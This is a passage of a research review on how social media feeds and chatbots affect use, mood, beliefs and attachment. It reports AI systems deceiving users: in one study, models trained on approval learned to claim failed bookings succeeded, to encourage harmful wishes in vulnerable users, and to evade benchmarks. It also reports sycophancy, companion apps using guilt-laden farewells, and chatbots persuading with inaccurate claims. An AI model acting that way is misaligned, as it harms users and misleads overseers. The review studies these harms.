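There is some reason to doubt the larger figure. If habit amplified the effect this much, the limits should have reduced use increasingly as old habits faded, but their effect shrank slightly over the 12 weeks. The researchers suggest that participants lost some motivation, which could have hidden the amplification. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that the tool eliminated self-control problems, although some people could postpone their limits. The surveys also guided participants to set limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that only offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

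The 31% includes time in web browsers, which people also use for shopping and work, though it is often described as a share of social media use. It also measures how much people overuse these apps by their own standards, whatever the cause. Overuse doesn't require a recommender system, since a person can also watch too much ordinary television.

### Mood after quitting

Other experiments paid people to leave a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues offered Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation freed an average of 60 minutes a day, and people reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment, they still used the Facebook app 22%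 less than the comparison group. This could be because their habit had weakened or because they had found life without Facebook better than they expected.

Leaving Facebook also lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD, more than any of the altered feeds did. The index combined policy views with exposure to polarizing news. The fall in affective polarization was not significant. News knowledge fell by 0.19 SD.

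*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, part of Meta's 2020 election project, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them to deactivate for six weeks and the rest to deactivate for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks off the platform. They asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into an index.

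The table compares these results with those for the payments and limits. Positive numbers mean people felt better, but each trial used somewhat different questions.

| Change | Reduction in use of the target apps | Effect on well-being or mood (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No Facebook, 2018 | 60 minutes a day | +0.09 |
| Payments for using six apps less, 2020 | 56 minutes a day | +0.09 |
| Self-imposed limits, 2020 | 22 minutes a day | +0.04, not significant |
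| No Facebook, 2020 | 37 minutes a day | +0.060 |
| No Instagram, 2020 | 20 minutes a day | +0.041, not significant after correction for multiple tests |

These effects are small. In the 2020 deactivation trial, the average change was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In the payments experiment, the gain came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

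The 2020 trial also tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The trial therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and the other apps people used instead. Giving up all of these could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if people missed them.

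The effect may also be larger in some groups than the average suggests. The estimate for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram was 0.111 SD, while no other group of Instagram users had a significant effect. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Both deactivation trials also excluded people who wanted too much money to quit, who may include those most attached to the platform.

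### A cleaner feed that made people feel worse

If hostile posts explain why people feel slightly better after quitting, removing those posts should help too. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested this with a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. For six weeks, the extension filtered the feeds of a randomly chosen group, hiding posts and comments that software predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. The comparison group saw either an unchanged feed or one with random posts removed.

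Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD (margin of error about ±0.1), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so the change probably didn't come just from seeing fewer posts.

The researchers think that people lost a form of company. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances than from large accounts. People who mainly used Reddit, which is organized around topics, were almost unaffected. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side came from the user's own side. An angry rant from a friend counts as toxic under the software's definition, but people can also learn from it what their friend cares about.

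This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, only 664 are in the main analysis, although dropout was similar in all groups. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through, so fewer people answered them. In a much larger trial, Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, one of which moved insults and outrage down, and detected no effect on well-being. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that toxic posts are the main reason people feel better after leaving Facebook.

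### How much of this comes from ranking

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ranking algorithm. Deactivating an account removes the ranked feed, but also notifications, autoplay, infinite scroll and friends' posts. The payments and limits reduced time spent in whole apps, and the toxicity filter removed some of the content the ranking supplied without changing the ranking.

The feed trials can isolate the effect of ranking because both groups kept the same notifications, endless scroll and friends. In the trial by Guess and colleagues, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, which is the best evidence here that engagement-based ranking itself holds people's attention. Companies' own tests isolate smaller changes, such as YouTube's use of reinforcement learning, which increased viewing time by 0.85%. These changes improved recommenders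 that already worked well, so the tests provide little evidence about the total effect of having one.

Facebook's reinforcement learning system for notifications raised activity by better selecting which ones to send. This result shows the effect of selecting notifications, but not the effect of receiving them at all. None of these studies isolates the effect of infinite scroll or autoplay. Researchers could test infinite scroll by giving some users a feed that stops after 50 posts but ranks them the same way.

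Even with such tests, the separate effects of ranking and endless scrolling might not add up to their combined effect, because each may owe much of its effect to the other. An endless feed of dull posts would hold few people for long, and excellent ranking would matter less if the feed ended after ten posts.

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on their experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) distinguish addictive features, which people would switch off if they chose in advance, from engaging features, which they would keep. They call for more research on this distinction, which matters for both courts and regulators.

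### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley. Her case was that the platforms had got her hooked in childhood and had made her psychological problems worse. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

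The judge refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in early July, and YouTube followed within a week. During the trial, YouTube had argued that it is not a social media platform (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). In late October, Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

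The first verdict, if it stands, could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. But it does not show how these platforms affect users in general, because the jury decided whether the companies' negligence contributed substantially to one person's harm, and people who sue are not a random sample of users. Conversely, as with radicalization on YouTube, an average can miss serious harm to a small share of users. If a design made 1% of users worse off by one standard deviation, even the 2020 deactivation trial would not have detected it.

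The small average effects in the deactivation trials are therefore compatible with Kaley's case, particularly since those trials studied adults for a few weeks and she had used the platforms since childhood.

The verdict is also weak evidence about ranking. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They had a legal reason to do this whether or not those features matter more than the order of the posts.

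### Whether heavy use is what people want

The evidence that recommenders influence use is stronger than the evidence that they influence beliefs. The clearest comparison is a study by Guess and colleagues, in which a chronological feed reduced time on the platforms without detectably changing political attitudes. The two effects were closer in size when Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, which raised engagement by 0.14 SD and shifted political views by 0.12 SD. Use is also far easier to measure, because platforms record it directly but have to ask people what they believe.

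Influence on use would be less troubling if people were getting more of what they enjoy. In the 2020 phone experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. In the 2018 trial, the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. After four weeks without it, the payment people wanted to stay away for another four fell by at most 14%, so it kept most of its value to them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

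But about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and the popularity of the limits suggests that many of them meant it. The averages also hide large differences between people. The model's estimates are that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Many people probably use their phones heavily because they want to, but that explanation fits the second group poorly.

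The price people put on an app can also overstate how much they value its existence. A student may demand $100 to leave Instagram because all her classmates are on it, and still prefer that none of them were. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others, who found that users appear to benefit from social media when considered individually, but that the overall effect is negative once harm to people who stay off it is included. In that case, people would use the app more than they collectively want to, even with perfect self-control.

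## Whether chatbots inherit the incentives of recommender systems

Companies that make chatbots can learn from how users respond, as social media platforms can, and some earn more when people stay longer. Whether a chatbot has the same incentives as a feed depends on what its company trains it to maximize and how the company makes money.

### Comparing a feed with a chatbot

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a loop that both kinds of system share. The system observes what a person does, infers something about them, adapts what it presents, and observes the response. The details differ:

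| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Clicks, follows, viewing time, reactions | Requests, corrections, personal disclosures, return visits |
| What it can produce | An order for posts that other people made | New text written for this user |
| What training rewards | Mostly engagement | At OpenAI, a mix that includes correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval |
| How fast it adapts | From one loading of the feed to the next | From one reply to the next |
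| What it remembers | Past behaviour on the platform | The current conversation and, with a memory feature, earlier ones |

A chatbot can learn much more about its users than a recommender can. A recommender can't tell why the two students Kasirzadeh and Evans describe clicked on the same articles, but a chatbot could ask them. People also tell chatbots what they are afraid of, or why they didn't like the last suggestion.

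A chatbot also has more ways to respond. If someone suspects a friend of lying, a feed can reassure them only if somebody has posted something suitable, whereas a chatbot can write an answer to their latest doubt.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot adapts. It responds to what the user has already said in the conversation, it may retrieve facts stored from earlier conversations, and the company may retrain the underlying model. Only retraining gives the model an incentive in the sense used here for recommenders. If a chatbot agrees with someone more and more over an evening, its model has not changed, and it is probably just responding to an increasingly one-sided conversation.

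Li and colleagues suggest that these features could connect observing people more closely with influencing them. They call this a hypothesis and say that no difference in the size of the effects has been demonstrated. The same information can also help a chatbot give better advice, so its influence depends heavily on what its training rewards.

### How training on user approval works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the engineers update the model to make highly rated replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others whether users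 like it.

The result depends on the weight of each signal, as in X's ranking formula. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan, and the reward for a reply is its quality plus w times the user's approval.

- A frank reply has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5. It scores 0.8 + 0.5w.
- A flattering reply has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.8. It scores 0.6 + 0.8w.

The flattering reply scores higher than the frank one when w is above two thirds. At w = 0.5, the frank reply scores 1.05 and the flattering one 1.00. Raising w to 1 changes the scores to 1.30 and 1.40.

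These weights shape the model itself, unlike the weights in X's formula, so correcting a mistake means retraining the model or going back to an older version.

A thumbs-up is also more deliberate than a click, so it is closer to a stated preference. But users usually give it right after reading the reply, before they know whether the advice was any good, so like X's score, it reflects immediate reactions rather than longer-term benefit.

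### Training a model only on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when approval is the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on the latest ratings and then collected new conversations, until the ratings stopped rising.

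| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
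| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too. The advice situation most resembles user tampering in recommenders, because the model got better ratings by first changing what the user did.

In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then made most users give sensible feedback. Only a small group, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions did not say outright that these users were gullible.

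A calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval by 0.5 among the 2% and lowers it by 0.5 among everyone else.

- Encouraging everyone changes average approval by (0.02 × 0.5) − (0.98 × 0.5) = −0.48.
- Encouraging only the 2% changes it by 0.02 × 0.5 = +0.01.

Harmful encouragement brings no net gain if the model can't tell users apart. But if it can identify vulnerable users, encouraging only them brings a small gain with no loss, however rare they are. Personalization therefore lets a system serve people better, but also lets it treat a few of them badly without affecting the rest.

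Of the two main remedies tested, adding standard safety examples made little difference, even when they were 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked best in every situation. In the booking situation, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

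Existing tests would also have missed much of the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user more than is warranted). When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. The added safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy-style conversations much safer.

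As in the recommender simulations, the researchers programmed the weakness that the system exploited. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they admit that their advice situation is unrealistic. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a system to find and exploit people who reward harmful replies. It doesn't show how many such people there are, or how much the other rewards that companies combine with approval would protect them.

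### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which this kind of training went wrong with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

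OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the business plan example, this would be like raising w above two thirds.

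OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the episode does not clearly show what effect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had on their own.

OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

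That A/B test was a poor check for this mistake because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on a test of approval.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early.

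In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This might discourage flattery that people later regret. But it also lengthens the training horizon, and in simulations, long horizons gave recommenders an incentive to change their users. The risk is probably smaller if OpenAI asks people whether a conversation helped them than if it infers satisfaction from how often they return.

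### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, in addition to the two in their main experiment. These included leading models as of September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. For each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, they wrote two opening messages, one leaning each way. They counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each model's reply. A model that gave everyone the same arguments would, on average, give as many for the user's leaning as against it.

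Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. This measure of sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people want more sycophancy. Telling some chatbots to be more sycophantic raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%. Participants found these chatbots slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose them again, though this last difference is barely distinguishable from chance. A company therefore seems to have little to gain from making its models more sycophantic than they already are.

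This is some evidence against a race towards flattery, but the incentive to flatter may still exist. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of flattery that users like best, as we would expect from training on approval. Some users may also want more flattery than the average user does. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, found that ChatGPT's praise irritated many users, but that people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought affirmation.

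Models also seem to hold back more criticism when a user is upset. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 Reddit posts in which people described their part in a conflict. The models often judged that the person had acted wrongly when asked to comment on "the narrator's actions", but they withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of these judgments when the user presented the same post as their own. Most models withheld more if they had information about the user's emotional state, especially if the user was lonely or distressed.

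Part of the basic difference may come from the wording, because only the first version asked for an evaluation. A friend might also not volunteer criticism unless asked. The wording can't explain the effect of loneliness and distress, since the researchers measured that effect against replies to the same posts when the user sent them without information about their emotional state. The seven models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

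### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and their makers have a more obvious reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell.

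Five of the apps used an emotionally manipulative reply in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used such replies.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the experiment and then sent it a goodbye message. They could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes.

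| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user hadn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protesting that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pleading that it needed the user | 42 | 0.9 |

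The most effective reply kept people about six times as long as a neutral goodbye, though that is only 82 extra seconds. It worked partly by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. In about three quarters of the 250 conversations reviewed in which the person kept writing, the person said again that they wanted to leave. An app that counts messages would record these people as more engaged, much as X counted angry replies.

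The risk of losing customers might deter companies only from the cruder tactics. In another experiment, people who read the pleading or arm-grabbing replies were much more likely to say they would stop using the app. Replies that hinted at something left to say, which had kept people chatting longest, did not have this effect.

De Freitas and colleagues suspect the apps' business models are responsible for the tactics, since the companies earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements. The audit can't confirm this. Several of the apps let people talk to a wide range of characters, and a possessive character may just be imitating fiction. The comparison group is also small, with only one wellness app. Nobody outside these companies knows whether they wrote the tactics into the chatbots' instructions, rewarded them in training or never noticed them.

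### Advertising, subscriptions and published rules

How a company makes money from a general-purpose chatbot affects how much it gains from longer conversations. With advertising, each extra message is another chance to show an ad. With a flat subscription, each extra message raises the company's computing costs and brings in nothing directly, so the company mainly needs people to renew. Business customers generally pay to get work done and have little reason to want their employees to chat for longer.

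This makes the incentive weaker than a social platform's but doesn't remove it. People who use a chatbot every day are probably more likely to renew, and some of the companion apps that used manipulative farewells sell subscriptions.

OpenAI has moved closer to the social media model. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, once said it had "no active plans to pursue advertising", as reported in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

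Ad revenue has also grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year in August, extrapolating from recent sales. In early December, after the Cyber Monday sales, Friar put the annualized figure at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). Some of that increase may be seasonal.

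ChatGPT's advertising system is a kind of recommender. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction and places the ad. Like a feed, it selects from existing items, but it uses the more revealing information that people give a chatbot.

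OpenAI says it keeps this system separate from ChatGPT's answers. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers and states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The author, Fidji Simo, earlier led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday. OpenAI also sells plans without ads and lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, which shows how directly the ads pay for free use.

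Anthropic has rejected advertising in its chatbot, Claude. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to keep people chatting longer and returning more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it benefits from drawing a contrast with ad-funded chatbots, and it has not ruled out changing its mind. The argument does fit YouTube's history, in which longer sessions left room for more ads.

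Both companies also publish guidelines for how their models should behave, which outsiders can use to judge the models. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but they had little effect until the company tested for sycophancy before a release.

OpenAI's promise about time spent is also hard to verify. A company could leave time out of its training rewards and still select for it by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one people use most. The A/B tests OpenAI described in 2025 included patterns of use, but OpenAI did not say how much those patterns counted. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who align the models. Auditors could start by checking how often OpenAI has released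 a version that people rated as more helpful but used less.

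## What conversation does to beliefs and attachment, compared with feeds

Researchers studying chatbot persuasion have mostly told the chatbot to be persuasive. Their trials therefore measure the effects of deliberate attempts to change minds, while most feed trials looked for side effects.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 77,000 responses from British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to take. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

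In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversational format contributed to this shift, since talking to a model was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

The experiments also separated several possible sources of persuasive power:

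| Change | Extra points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted effect on opinion, open models | +2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Giving the model personal data | +0.43 |

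The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.50-point difference most likely comes from how OpenAI trained the later one after its initial training. The difference is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The method of choosing replies works much like a feed's ranking system, but selects for persuasion instead of engagement. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

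The amount of information in a conversation explains much of the rest. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Some psychological techniques, such as tying an argument to the person's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be more a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason people were persuaded, because a model told to make up information did no better. The most persuasive combination of these methods moved opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

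A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Voters in three elections

Opinions about a presidential candidate are harder to move than opinions about an unfamiliar policy. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested this by having chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates around the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

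The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Donald Trump. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that this is about four times the effect of advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times the American ones. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

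In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that about a third of the effect remained after a month, and that the shift reached double digits in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though bigger than an advertisement's.

Rand gives a more dramatic figure in The Star's *Studies* (2025), saying that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched when asked how they would vote that day. They answered in the same survey that included the conversation, and some could have switched back before voting.

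### Human experts, and what remained months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The AI moved participants' attitudes by about 13.9 points. Elite debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9, and ordinary people by 4.7. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

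The AI's speed accounts for its lead over the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. This counts against the idea that the AI won through special insight into each person's psychology.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the AI's effect lasted for months, which makes it hard to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers.

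Participants also received £1 and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Changes in attitude are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to get people to sign real petitions and give money, but found no correlation between a chatbot's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. A chatbot that moves an opinion by 10 points may therefore change behaviour by much less, or by more.

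### What personal data added

Personal data was one of the weakest influences in the *Levers* experiments, even though the usual fear about recommender systems is that detailed data about a person gives a machine power over them. The data, which included people's age, gender, party, ideology and their own explanation of their opinion, added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). That is less than a twentieth of the average effect, and no method of using the data added more than one point. Other results are less consistent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, but also large studies that found little gain from personalization over a good generic prompt. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also describes the findings as conflicting, and suggests that differences in how researchers use the data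 may explain some of the disagreement. A few survey answers also contain much less information than a platform gets from years of clicks, or a chatbot from months of personal conversations. Even without a profile, a chatbot can tailor its arguments to what the person has just said, which leaves less for a profile to add.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these participants discussed a subject that researchers had chosen. To find out what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

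After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end, each person in one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

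| Treatment | Effect on opinions (SD) | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The hidden campaign had about a tenth of the effect of the single conversation, barely distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up.

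One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned it to only a third of the treated group. The researchers then added feed-like prompts, putting an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page, and by the end 60% had seen a mention.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference, though. If the instructions had no effect on the 40% who never saw a mention, the average effect on the others was

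0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The people who did see mentions had only about three to five such conversations each, and a remark in passing is a much weaker treatment than a whole discussion.

The assistant could persuade people about a subject when they discussed it. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had instructions to present social media favourably to a randomly chosen group, whose views became 0.168 SD more favourable than those of participants who had a balanced discussion. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 SD.

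The experiment may understate or overstate how much influence companies could have. Velez and colleagues told the assistant to be discreet, and a company might accept more suspicion in return for more influence. People may also ask chatbots about candidates much more often before an election than they ask about basic income in an ordinary week. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income partly because it offers many openings and few people have firm views on it, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

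### A month with a warmer chatbot

Repeated use could also affect how people feel about the chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. A setting of −1 made the model cold and formal, and +1 made it very eager to build a relationship.

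After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction. People who used warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended than people who used cold ones. The difference averaged 6 points over the month and grew during that time. They were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. This combination of liking something less and wanting it more resembles the habits and temptations that Allcott and colleagues measured in phone use. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person developed it.

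The effects were strongest at a setting of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer would have moved it closer to 0.5.

A behavioural measure of attachment gave a less clear result. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. On average, they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

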